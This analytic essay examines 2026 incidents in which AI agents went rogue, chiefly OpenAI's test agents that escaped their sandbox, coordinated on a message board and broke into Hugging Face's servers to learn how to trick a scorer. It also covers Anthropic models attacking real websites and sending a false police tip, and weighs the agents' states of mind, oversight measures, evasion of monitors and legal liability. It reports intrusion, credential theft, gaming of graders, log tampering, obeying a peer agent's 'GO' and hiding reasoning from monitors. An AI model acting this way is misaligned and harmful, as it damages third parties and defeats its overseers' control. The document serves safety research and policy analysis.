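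A model's suspicion that it is being tested makes bad results harder to interpret, as well as good ones. A model that does damage because it thinks the situation isn't real has not consciously disregarded a risk to anyone, although it may have been careless about whether its belief was true. The belief can be wrong, as it was in the incidents Anthropic assessed in September. Some tests also have real consequences. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test with an open internet connection, in which Mythos 5's unsanctioned actions affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs.

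## Real incidents and what the agents' reasoning showed

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to. Records of most of the agents' actions and written reasoning survive, so we can ask what they were trying to do and what they noticed before the break-in.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software weakness into a working attack. To pass a task, an agent has to retrieve hidden data called a flag. The agents were instructed to use one particular weakness and warned that any other method would fail. They were supposed to work alone, without access to the internet. Some of the tasks may be impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's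 models.

Agents that were stuck discovered they could leave each other notes on a server that supplied them with software. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated the episode with Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents that used this message board between July 8 and July 13, about 700 of which joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's technical report states that the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code.

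### What the agents were after

Neither OpenAI nor the outside investigators think the agents wanted to harm Hugging Face, but they describe the motive differently. OpenAI stresses that the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. METR found that the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task before the attack, within hours of setting up the message board. However, they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would check a record of their actions and fail any agent that had got its flag without using the intended method. The investigators told Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked so that they could trick it.

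The investigators had an AI model sort the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Most agents gave more than one reason.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
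| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program it was supposed to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The scorer was the main reason for about 60 of them, and solutions or records of other attempts were the main reason for about 30. METR warns that these two motives are hard to separate, since an agent might want records of earlier attempts for either purpose. OpenAI also accepts that reasoning about the scorer kept many agents attacking Hugging Face days after they had the correct flag. The two accounts therefore differ mostly in emphasis. METR's account explains the timing better, because an agent that can already produce the flag has less reason to steal it. However, a worked solution that used the permitted weakness would still have been useful.

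The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test checked only the flag, so any of them could have passed by submitting it, and the attack did not improve their scores.

The third row of the table is the most troubling for anyone trying to predict what such agents will do. Two-thirds of the agents were interested in access or credentials that might be useful to the group, and METR found that agents often had no clear idea of how the attack would help them. This resembles Bostrom's argument that resources are useful for almost any goal. An agent that collects access because it might be useful has no obvious point at which to stop, unlike an agent that wants to know how a scorer works, which can stop once it finds out.

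### Doubts, refusals and a go-ahead

Many of the agents recognised that Hugging Face was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another, in a passage that OpenAI published, noted that it was attacking a third party with a leaked credential, called this "arguably unauthorized" and added, "Could be risky. Yet goal solution." A third acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR looked for such recognition in samples of only 10 to 30 transcripts, so its frequency is uncertain. The investigators saw no agent conclude that breaking into Hugging Face was an intended part of the test.

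A small minority of agents refused. One called what the others were doing "clearly unethical" and wrote, "We won't." Another described it as "clearly infrastructure hacking" and decided not to join. According to METR, a third suspected that another agent was behind some malicious uploads and decided to keep away. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon took part, though some perhaps only briefly.

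Other agents joined in but set limits on what they would do. One found that it could restart or delete Hugging Face's servers and decided not to because the ethical risks were too great, but it kept using its unauthorized access. Another wanted to email the owner of a private dataset to ask for permission to see it, and sought consent on the message board. An agent vetoed the email because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the first agent complied. Judging by the name on the veto, it came from the same agent that had helped hundreds of others break into the company by finding the exposed Hugging Face credentials and working out the first way in.

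One agent was about to run code on Hugging Face's systems but stopped. It reasoned, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm," and noted that its instructions did not cover Hugging Face. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent wrote, "Wow crucial: GO authorization arrived!" and carried on, although the second agent had no more right than it did to authorise an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI presents this as an example of agents adopting goals from one another without enough distrust.

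No agent alerted a human. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered doing so. Some thought it was not their task, some saw no way to do it and did not look for one, and some reported the problem to the message board instead.

### How far the transcripts can be trusted

Three people worked on the investigation at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they delegated most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had also taken part in the attack. METR reports that the model made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. For example, when an agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description, the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators saw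 no sign that the model had lied to them, but they could not rule it out.

The counts are less reliable than the quotations, because the investigators had no time to check the classification of motives in detail. Anyone can read an agent's statement that an attack is unauthorised and judge what it means. However, the quotations are a selection. OpenAI let the investigators publish only thirty passages of reasoning word for word, and it chose which passages to include in its own account.

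An agent's written reasoning may also be a poor guide to why it acted, as the mismatches in Mythos 5's reasoning showed. Some evidence suggests that these agents were not writing for an audience. At least 20% of them wanted to tamper with the record of their actions, but METR found none that reasoned about disguising their chain of thought to fool the scorer. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that the agents rarely seemed to want to deceive humans. Some agents also wrote that their own conduct was unauthorised, which an agent trying to look good would probably not have done.

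### Which state of mind fits the agents

The agents intended both to break into Hugging Face's systems and to copy private data, because these were their means of learning about the scorer. Other harms to the company, such as the work of shutting the agents out and replacing its credentials, were side effects that did not advance the agents' plan.

The agents' behaviour seems to have followed the goal, as Bratman's account of intention would predict. A leading coordinator on the message board hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the programs in its test, and assigned other agents to look for a link. When they found none, it appeared to lose interest, although its transcript ends soon afterwards and it may have run out of time. Most of the agents would probably have had no reason to attack if someone had told them how the scorer really worked, whereas that information would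 not have mattered to an agent that wanted to hurt Hugging Face.

Copying a company's private data is hard to separate from the harm of the company losing control of it, so on any sensible view of closeness, the agents intended at least this part of the harm. If they said that they wanted only the information and foresaw the breach of privacy without intending it, their excuse would be no better than the cavers' in Foot's example.

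An agent that wrote that its user had not authorised access to Hugging Face had knowledge of one circumstance of the attack, the lack of permission. There is much less evidence that the agents were practically certain of any damage beyond the break-in itself, because the published reasoning is mostly about scope and ethics and seldom predicts what would happen to the company.

Recklessness best describes how the agents that voiced doubts treated that further damage. They were aware of some risk, and a better test score could not justify it. The fit is imperfect because "Could be risky" may refer to a risk to Hugging Face or to the risk that the scorer would disqualify the agent. The agent that left the servers running is a clearer case, since it identified damage its access could do, avoided that damage, and kept using the access.

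Negligence may describe some of the others. METR found that agents often took on a role in one of the group's projects without much deliberation. Such an agent may never have thought about Hugging Face's interests, though it had all the information it needed to consider them. The agents' one well-documented factual error was about the scorer. This error does not make them negligent towards Hugging Face, because it concerned what they stood to gain. Correcting it would have stopped many of them, but only by removing their reason to attack.

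It is harder to tell whether the agents were indifferent. Another agent's go-ahead ended the first agent's doubts, though it did not make the attack any less harmful to Hugging Face. The first agent seems to have given weight to permission and little or none to the damage, even though it had used the word "harm". A kinder explanation is that it believed the message was a genuine authorisation and assumed somebody had considered the damage. OpenAI had trained the research model to work with other agents, which may have made it too ready to trust them.

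The agents could care about something besides their own success. Many ran experiments that could ruin their own chances to give the others information. One was reluctant to give up its remaining time, but agreed because it reasoned that the result had "high value to many". This concern for their peers rarely extended to the company they were attacking. Duff would ask whether anything other than indifference could explain the omission. Training that rewarded persistence might explain it, since an agent fixed on its task may overlook a company it would have spared if it had stopped to think. However, this explanation doesn't cover the agents that did stop to think and then continued.

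The agents that refused gave ethical reasons real weight, and those that limited their attacks gave them some, like the driver who swerves to avoid other cars while fleeing the police. About 95% of the agents ran on the same model, so most of this variation probably occurred within that model, and a few transcripts aren't enough to attribute a single state of mind to it. What an agent had read on the message board and how long it had been stuck may have affected its behavior as much as any settled attitude to harm.

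The harm to Hugging Face was not catastrophic, and the investigators' agreement with OpenAI excluded whether the agents would have done something worse. The agent that declined to delete servers is weak evidence that some of them would have refused to do greater damage. There is no evidence either way for the several hundred that never mentioned a limit. An agent that gives harm a small weight and one that gives it none may behave identically when the harm is moderate and differ only when it is very large.

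### What OpenAI's staff knew

OpenAI did not want its agents to attack anyone, and there is no sign that its staff expected it. On July 17, the day after Hugging Face announced a break-in, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. It did not know that its own agents were responsible. That rules out purpose and knowledge on OpenAI's part and leaves recklessness, negligence or no fault.

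The choice between these depends on what staff had seen beforehand. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew attention to several signs that OpenAI had missed or not acted on. OpenAI gives the dates of these signs in its technical report.

| Date | What staff saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet when they were not allowed to | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board |
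| June 27 | A security alert, which responders traced to ExploitGym agents using a message board and moving through the network | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test |
| July 4–5 | The software server failed under the agents' activity, and responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it | OpenAI took the server offline, rebuilt it and closed the known routes |
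| July 7 | | OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests |
| July 19 | An alert about unusual activity on the rebuilt server | OpenAI stopped the tests and linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day |

The people who responded on June 27 come closest to recklessness. They knew that agents under test were communicating through an unapproved channel and using it to get further into the company's network, and they let the test continue. But to be reckless about the attack on Hugging Face, they would have had to be aware of a substantial risk to outsiders, and the signs they had were of trouble inside OpenAI. On May 26, agents in an unrelated training run had used exposed credentials to create files on the Hugging Face site. If the June responders had known about this sign of risk to Hugging Face, it would have been much harder for them to say that they foresaw only an internal problem.

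The people who approved the restart on July 7 had a more serious warning, because an intruder had just taken control of a server that the tests relied on. But they had also removed the shared credentials and blocked the routes they knew of. These repairs are evidence against indifference, and they may have led staff to honestly believe that the danger had passed. The tests also had a legitimate purpose: to find out how dangerous the models were before deciding on safeguards. In law, such a purpose helps justify a risk, as the dying patient helps justify the ambulance driver's, but it does not excuse taking more risk than the purpose requires.

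Negligence is easier to establish, because it does not depend on whether the leaders knew about the message board in July. One team had seen it in May and another had traced an alert to it in June, and a reasonable developer would have made sure that both told the leaders. OpenAI was already monitoring the written reasoning of many of its other models but not of the agents in these tests, and it says that its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach. OpenAI admits a lapse only in its summary, where it says that some early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response. In the technical report, published the same day, it says only that they "could have triggered an earlier response".

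When OpenAI reviewed old transcripts after the attack, it also learned that it had rewarded similar behaviour in training. In one task, an agent broke into the place where a reference program was stored, copied it and received a high reward. Attempts to probe forbidden parts of the system became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. Staff who did not know about this in June cannot have consciously disregarded it, but a developer that trains its models to be persistent has good reason to check what they do when a task cannot be done.

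Almost all of the evidence about OpenAI's staff comes from OpenAI. The outside investigators had agreed not to assess the company's safeguards or its response, and they did not check its account of the warning signs. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed the company, according to Axios, so more evidence may emerge. Employees' messages to each other from June and early July would be better evidence of recklessness than anything published so far.

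### Incidents at Anthropic

The agents that attacked Hugging Face understood that they were dealing with a real company. In the incidents that Anthropic assessed in September, some of its own models also attacked real systems. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that these models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs, and Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package.

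To test how much this false information mattered, Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that Mythos 5 was not in a simulation. The model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and still took offensive actions. The negligent agent in the two-route example switches routes after a similar correction, but Mythos 5 did not stop, so its mistake about the simulation cannot fully explain its actions. The result is consistent with both recklessness and indifference, and one edited transcript is not enough to distinguish them. In some of the original incidents, the models tried to stop the task, which suggests that they gave some weight to possible harm at least some of the time.

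Much less is public about the reasoning behind two incidents in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. One is the case of the stopped evaluation jobs on the shared server. The user had warned the model to be careful, so it is less likely that the model was completely unaware of the risk, but it may still not have known whose jobs the command would end. In the other, an early version of the model made internal technical material public against the wishes of the employee it was working for. It may have published the material as a means of delivering the work, with the exposure of company information as a side effect. Anthropic called both incidents reckless, but without evidence of what the model had noticed, neither can be shown to meet the legal definition.

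In October 2026, Anthropic reported further cases of Claude taking unintended actions on real websites, including some that belonged to US government agencies, during tests and internal use. Usually the model had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic judged the effects minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Working around a restriction is deliberate, as it was for the agents that aimed to trick the ExploitGym scorer, but it does not show that the model intended, or even foresaw, harm to the people who ran the websites.

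One of these cases had an identifiable victim. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, but a detective might have wasted time on it, or an innocent person might have come under suspicion. The model was aware of that risk if it understood that the website was real and that an officer might act on the tip, but it was at most negligent if it thought the form was part of an exercise. In either case, it could have made the false statement deliberately.

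It took two months for the tip to be detected and reported, a delay the police called unacceptable. Anthropic could not have consciously disregarded that particular incident before it noticed the tip. But it had chosen to give the model access to real websites, so it could reasonably have been expected to check what the model sent to them.

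## Which oversight measures suit which state of mind

Anthropic could have caught the false tip to the Philadelphia police by checking what its model sent out, whatever the model's state of mind. Many other safeguards work only on an agent in a particular state of mind. For example, a warning may stop an agent that has overlooked a danger, but not one that is indifferent to it.

The two-route example shows how much the measures differ. All four agents prefer the risky Route A, on the shared server, to the harmless Route B, which is worth 9.

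| Measure | Reckless (values A at 9.4) | Indifferent (10) | Negligent (9.8) | Purposeful (10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A monitor looks for worries in the written reasoning | Finds one, if the agent is candid | Probably finds nothing | Finds little | Finds the plan, unless the agent hides it |
| Stopping to ask for help becomes worth 9.5 | Stops | Carries on | Carries on | Carries on |
| Somebody corrects the risk estimate | Carries on | Carries on | Takes B | Carries on |
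| Somebody closes Route A | Takes B | Takes B | Takes B | Takes B |
| Somebody locks other people's jobs | Takes A harmlessly | Takes A harmlessly | Takes A harmlessly | Takes B |

### Risks that the agent writes down

A reckless agent has noticed the risk, so its reasoning may contain a sentence that reveals this. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote such sentences, but OpenAI's monitors were not reading them at the time. OpenAI later tested its monitors on the records of the incident and concluded that its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach.

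This is the most direct evidence that monitoring an agent's reasoning could have helped in a real incident, but OpenAI was assessing its own measures. It also knew what to look for, and used its findings from the investigation to make its monitor better at detecting this kind of behaviour. A monitor tuned on one break-in will probably detect that break-in, so a harder test would use incidents its builders had never seen. It would also count false alarms, because staff who get too many alarms stop reading them.

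Someone also has to act on the alarm. In June, on-call staff traced an alert to agents taking the same test and let the test continue. OpenAI now expects people who receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also working on ending evaluations automatically when nobody responds. The new rule affects the staff's state of mind as well as the agents' behaviour, because people who need a reason to carry on will find it hard to say later that they never considered the risk.

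Permission checks depend less on what the agent writes. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a second model can review any action that needs elevated permissions, then block it or ask the user. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes preliminary experiments in which this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run tested. Because the reviewer evaluates the action, it can also stop an agent that never noticed the risk or never cared about it.

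The largest effect came from changing the agents' working conditions. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model taking ExploitGym compromises systems outside its task. Running the model with the instructions and surrounding software from OpenAI's products could reduce this tendency by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI calls this result preliminary too, and its technical report attributes the settings to ChatGPT in one place and to Codex in another. The Codex instructions encourage the model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions.

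Such a large drop is hard to reconcile with a settled wish to break into other companies. It suggests that the model gives considerable weight to what people tell it, which fits the agent whose doubts ended when another agent posted "GO". But a model that obeyed instructions and gave no weight to outsiders' interests could show the same drop, and it would be safe only where its instructions covered the harm. The software also changed along with the instructions, so the comparison does not show how much of the drop the instructions caused.

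OpenAI also wants to train its models to stop safely. Tasks that may have been impossible seem to have driven much of the July incident. Tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on their message board. Agents with more room to reason were also more likely to join the board. The company is expanding its use of graders that reward a model for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping. This seems a sensible response, but OpenAI has not reported any measured effect.

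In the two-route example, a reward of 9.5 for stopping to ask for help changes only the reckless agent's choice. A reward above 10 would stop the indifferent agent too, but that agent would also stop on an empty server, because it values an empty server and one full of other people's work equally. A grader can avoid this by rewarding a stop only when there is real danger. The indifferent agent would then learn to recognise what the grader counts as dangerous, which is useful as long as the grader is right.

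### A penalty that fell on the reasoning

Monitors can find worries only if agents keep writing them down. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who counted only the openly discussed shortcuts would have overestimated the improvement. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

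The same kind of penalty could make a reckless agent look indifferent. Suppose the reckless agent in the two-route example writes that Route A may destroy somebody's work, then takes it anyway. After training that penalises such remarks, it takes Route A without comment. It still puts the risk at 30% and gives the loss a weight of 2, but its transcript now looks like that of an agent that never cared about other people's work. The transcript could also have come from the negligent agent, which thinks the risk is hardly worth mentioning.

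An overseer who misread the transcript might choose the wrong remedy. If the overseer thought the agent had misjudged the risk, they might try to correct its estimate, which would achieve nothing because the estimate was already right. If they thought the agent was indifferent, they might not make Route B slightly more reliable, although that would be enough to change the agent's choice. To establish that the agent knew of the risk, the overseer would have to ask what it could hardly have missed, as Judge Lippman did about the driver on the wrong side of the parkway.

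Google's result concerns shortcuts on tasks, and a model might treat risks to other people differently. Still, penalizing a sentence on any subject gives a model an incentive to leave it out. Developers create this incentive when they lower a model's reward for writing down worrying reasoning, but not when they use that reasoning to stop a run or fix a badly designed task.

### Harm that goes unmentioned

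An indifferent agent may say nothing about a harm even without being trained to keep quiet, because the harm makes no difference to its decision. An overseer can learn more by making the harm larger. If the loss on the shared server were ten times worse, the reckless agent's weight for it would rise from 2 to 20. It would then value Route A at 4 and take Route B, while the indifferent agent would still value Route A at 10. This comparison is especially useful for judging the risk of catastrophe, since two agents that both accept a small harm may behave very differently when the harm is enormous.

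METR has asked for the kind of access that such a trial would need. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent researchers to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. The researchers would ask what "motives" lay behind the misbehaviour and whether the agent would have done something worse in different circumstances. They might also remove parts of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes. They would have many cases to study, since METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

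Without trials like these, it would be unwise to rely on an agent's reluctance to do serious harm. A penalty for side effects can give the harm an artificial weight in the agent's decisions, or a lock can prevent the harm. Somebody outside the task can also ask whom an action will affect before the agent takes it. If the reviewer is another AI model, it must not slip into the agent's point of view, because its job is to notice people whom the agent ignores. The model that read the Hugging Face transcripts for METR often made this mistake.

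Training in concern is the only one of these measures meant to change how much weight the agent gives to harm. OpenAI plans to train its models more on the risks of destructive actions, unauthorised access and harm to third parties. It has reported no measured effect, and even a good result would be hard to interpret. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether companies have trained their models to game the alignment benchmarks they report. A model that has learned what graders want may do well on a test of concern and still ignore other people when it expects nobody to check.

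### Aims that the agent has reason to hide

An agent that needs a harm to happen has reason to hide this, because an overseer who finds out can ruin its plan. The overseer so has to look for concealed goals, for instance by comparing the agent's written reasoning with its activations. It may also help to move or remove the thing at risk and see whether the agent follows it, as Terror Bomber follows the children to another building.

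OpenAI found that agents trying to fool the automated scorer in the July incident were "highly explicit" about it in their reasoning. Some agents also tried to alter records of their actions, but none of the attempts OpenAI saw affected the logs that its graders and monitors read. Deceptive agents may therefore be easy to catch if they are trying to deceive something other than the monitor. An agent that expected a monitor to read its reasoning, and needed to deceive that monitor, would have more reason to leave the deception out of its reasoning.

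In an exercise at Anthropic, a researcher playing a misbehaving model got past the company's monitors with modest effort, but METR (2026) judged that the monitors would have caught him almost immediately if they had also covered his notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that fooling the monitors would be very hard for current models. Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) describes a similar exercise at OpenAI, which found weaknesses in the monitoring as it stood on July 21. OpenAI says it has since patched those that affected its production safeguards, though METR has not checked. The Anthropic exercise suggests that monitoring can work well on agents that plan in writing, but it would work less well if agents learned in training to leave their plans out of what they write.

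The measures that suit a purposeful agent depend on whether it wants the harm as a means to something else or for its own sake. If the harm is a means, an overseer can make it useless to the agent. For example, most of the July agents would probably have had no reason to attack if an overseer had told them how the scorer really worked. If the agent wants the harm for its own sake, an overseer would have to contain, retrain or stop using the agent.

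### Mistakes that information can correct

A negligent agent is the easiest to correct, because it changes course once it learns about the danger. Some evidence supports this. Feedback about earlier errors seemed to help in the trial where agents did favours for one another, and reasoning before acting seemed to help in Anthropic's steering experiments.

Greater capability should help too, though it does not prevent every mistake. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 before its release, the model completed some tasks that no public model had managed in METR's earlier evaluations, but it occasionally misinterpreted nuanced instructions. A very capable agent may still misunderstand which files it is allowed to delete, and a clearer instruction may be enough to prevent that.

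Negligence is also a convenient diagnosis for a developer, because it suggests that the remedy is to repair the agent's surroundings. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) repeats a critic's complaint that Anthropic told Congress its models' attacks on outsiders were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later retreated from this claim, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed the company could have handled the matter better.

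In Anthropic's own experiment with an edited transcript, Mythos 5 did not stop when it had better information, which is a good reason to doubt the diagnosis. Correcting the configuration would have kept the model away from real companies on that occasion, but it would not have changed that behaviour.

### What a low risk rating rests on

An AI company that says its models pose little risk may mean that the models are not inclined to do harm, that its safeguards would stop them, or that the models are not capable enough to succeed. *Landmark new METR report*, an 80,000 Hours podcast about an earlier METR report, similarly groups the evidence under motive, opportunity and means. A model that lacks any one of these poses little danger, but an overseer needs to know which one is missing and how long it is likely to stay missing.

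In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from other kinds of misalignment. If severe and pervasive misalignment did exist, the company thinks it only "somewhat likely" that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe.

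Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

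METR's review was fairly lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the risk report. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication, though METR made no redactions and kept all its conclusions. A more thorough investigation might find evidence that is more or less favorable about the models' motives.

If METR is right, we can infer little about the models' state of mind from the low rating. The indifferent agent in the two-route example would also be harmless if it did not know how to use the shared server, and would become dangerous once it learned. A rating that depends on limited ability needs frequent revision. In June, METR could not put an upper limit on Mythos 5's abilities using its tasks, although it thought the model's progress was roughly on trend. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November,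 agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

In July, OpenAI could not have relied on its agents being incapable of serious harm. Barry (2026), in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, argues that expert assessments and cybersecurity benchmarks already gave reason to expect that leading models could carry out an attack like the one on Hugging Face. That left OpenAI with only the agents' motives and its safeguards for protection, and it had left some of its best safeguards switched off for these tests.

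### Whether overseers should ignore motives

Trying to work out what an agent wants may seem misplaced, because engineers can design a system to limit damage without knowing whether the code it runs is malicious or merely faulty. *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (Horatau, 2026) takes a security engineer's view of the incident and describes a familiar design failure. OpenAI separated the agents from one another but let them all reach a shared component that had network access. Engineers of modern browsers, by contrast, assume that hostile code will eventually escape its sandbox, the isolated space in which it runs, so they add further defences to limit the damage.

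This is a strong objection, because evidence about motives is unreliable. Models may recognise tests, and their written reasoning may leave out what matters. A limit on effects can protect people from an agent in any of the four states of mind. OpenAI accepts much of this argument in its plans, which include stronger isolation and several independent layers of network control, so that one failure does not give access to everything else.

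An agent's motives affect how hard it will try to get around a limit. Closing Route A makes every agent in the two-route example worse off, by amounts ranging from 0.4 for the reckless agent to 1 for the indifferent and purposeful ones, so they all have a reason to look for a way around the restriction. Locking other people's jobs leaves three of them no worse off, because they can still finish the task on the shared server. Only the purposeful agent has any reason to break the lock. An engineer who knows that a harm would be a side effect can often put the limit on the harm itself and leave the agent free to do its work.

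In July, the agents had to get past the restriction on internet access to reach what they were looking for. OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox, but the agents found previously unknown weaknesses in software the sandbox relied on. Better isolation would have made this harder. Training the agents to give up on impossible tasks might also have led fewer of them to try.

Limits on effects should still come first, since an engineer can set them before anyone understands the agent. After an incident, the agent's motives matter more, because the developer must decide whether to run the same model again and what to change. Outsiders need some of the developer's evidence about those motives to judge that decision. In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) criticises OpenAI's technical report for quoting almost none of the agents' reasoning.

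Some harms are also difficult to prevent without removing access an agent needs for its work. An assistant that handles someone's correspondence has to be able to send messages, and a lock that stops it from sending a false tip to the police would also stop it from sending a true one. Someone therefore has to check each message before it goes out, or have good reason to think that the assistant will not invent evidence.

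## Liability when nobody meant the harm

An AI agent may get past its developer's safeguards and do serious damage without anyone having committed a crime. Abbott and Sarch (2019), in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, imagine a program that buys class materials for new students at Harvard. From students' online discussions of engineering projects, it learns to buy radioactive material on the dark web. It has the material shipped to student housing, and students die. The programmers and the university had lawful aims, took reasonable care and could not have foreseen the purchase.

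A person who sent the material there, knowing what it would do, could go to prison. The program can't, because it is not a legal person, and the people behind it lack the guilty mind that a serious crime normally requires. Abbott and Sarch call this a Hard AI Crime, a term they reserve for cases in which a machine does what would be a crime if a human did it and no identifiable person has acted culpably. The term excludes the use of an AI built to steal bank details, because the person who built it for that purpose is culpable.

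Civil law leaves a smaller gap. A victim who sues for negligence only has to show that a reasonable developer would have taken more care, whatever this developer's state of mind. But the families in the Harvard case would lose that claim too, because the programmers did take reasonable care. They could recover damages only under strict liability.

The gap became a practical problem in 2026. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House wants lawsuits, not new rules, to keep AI safe, but that experts doubt US law covers agents that act against everyone's wishes. In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) expects conflict over who will pay.

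### The July break-in under computer-crime law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 is the main federal hacking statute in the United States. Several of its offences could apply to a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, and they differ in the state of mind they require about the act and about the damage.

| Offence | What the defendant must do | State of mind about damage |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining information, section 1030(a)(2) | Intentionally access a computer without authorisation | No damage needed |
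| Sending harmful code, section 1030(a)(5)(A) | Knowingly cause the transmission of a program or command | Intent |
| Reckless damage, section 1030(a)(5)(B) | Intentionally access a computer without authorisation | Recklessness |
| Damage and loss, section 1030(a)(5)(C) | Intentionally access a computer without authorisation | None |

In *AI Gone Rogue*, the lawyers Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) argue that a company in OpenAI's position could face a charge of reckless damage. OpenAI gave a highly capable model the task of exploiting software weaknesses, deliberately reduced its safeguards, and left it a restricted connection to the outside world. A prosecutor could call this reckless disregard of a known risk.

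That argument establishes only half of the offence. Recklessness is enough for the damage, but the access must be intentional. Switching off a safeguard may be reckless, but it is not accessing somebody's computer. The agents did intend to get into Hugging Face's systems, and many of them wrote that they had no permission, but an agent is not a person who can commit the offence. There is no sign that anyone at OpenAI, where the staff could commit it, intended to enter those systems, and the staff meant the agents to stay inside the test.

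Cohen and colleagues find some support in *United States v. Morris*, a 1991 appeal. In 1988 Robert Morris, a Cornell graduate student, released a worm (a program that copies itself between computers) to show how weak network security was. He had tried to limit how often it copied itself, but he misjudged the rate, and machines at universities and military sites crashed. Morris argued that the statute required intent to cause the damage as well as intent to gain access. The court held that it required intent only for the access, and upheld his conviction.

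So Morris was guilty even though the damage was a side effect that he had tried to prevent. This precedent is unfavorable to anyone who deliberately sends a program into other people's computers. But Morris had written the worm to enter machines where he had no account, partly by guessing passwords, whereas OpenAI had tried to confine its agents. In the other case that Cohen and colleagues cite, *Bowen v. Porsche Cars*, a court let a claim proceed over a remote software update that had unintentionally damaged a car's system. That precedent is limited in a similar way, because Porsche had meant to send the update.

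By August 2026, no court had decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes an intrusion, or whether the statute applies to frontier models. A court could treat the agents' intention as the company's, or it could hold that a developer intends a break-in if it runs an agent knowing that the agent will break in again. The second argument gets stronger with every incident. However, Congress replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in 1986 to focus on people who clearly mean to enter, so even knowing for certain that an agent will break in might not be enough to establish intent.

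Hugging Face would have the same difficulty if it sued under the act, because it can sue only if someone violated the act. The act also rules out claims for the negligent design of software, which would fit best here. The company could sue for negligence under state law, though many states restrict such claims when the loss is purely financial.

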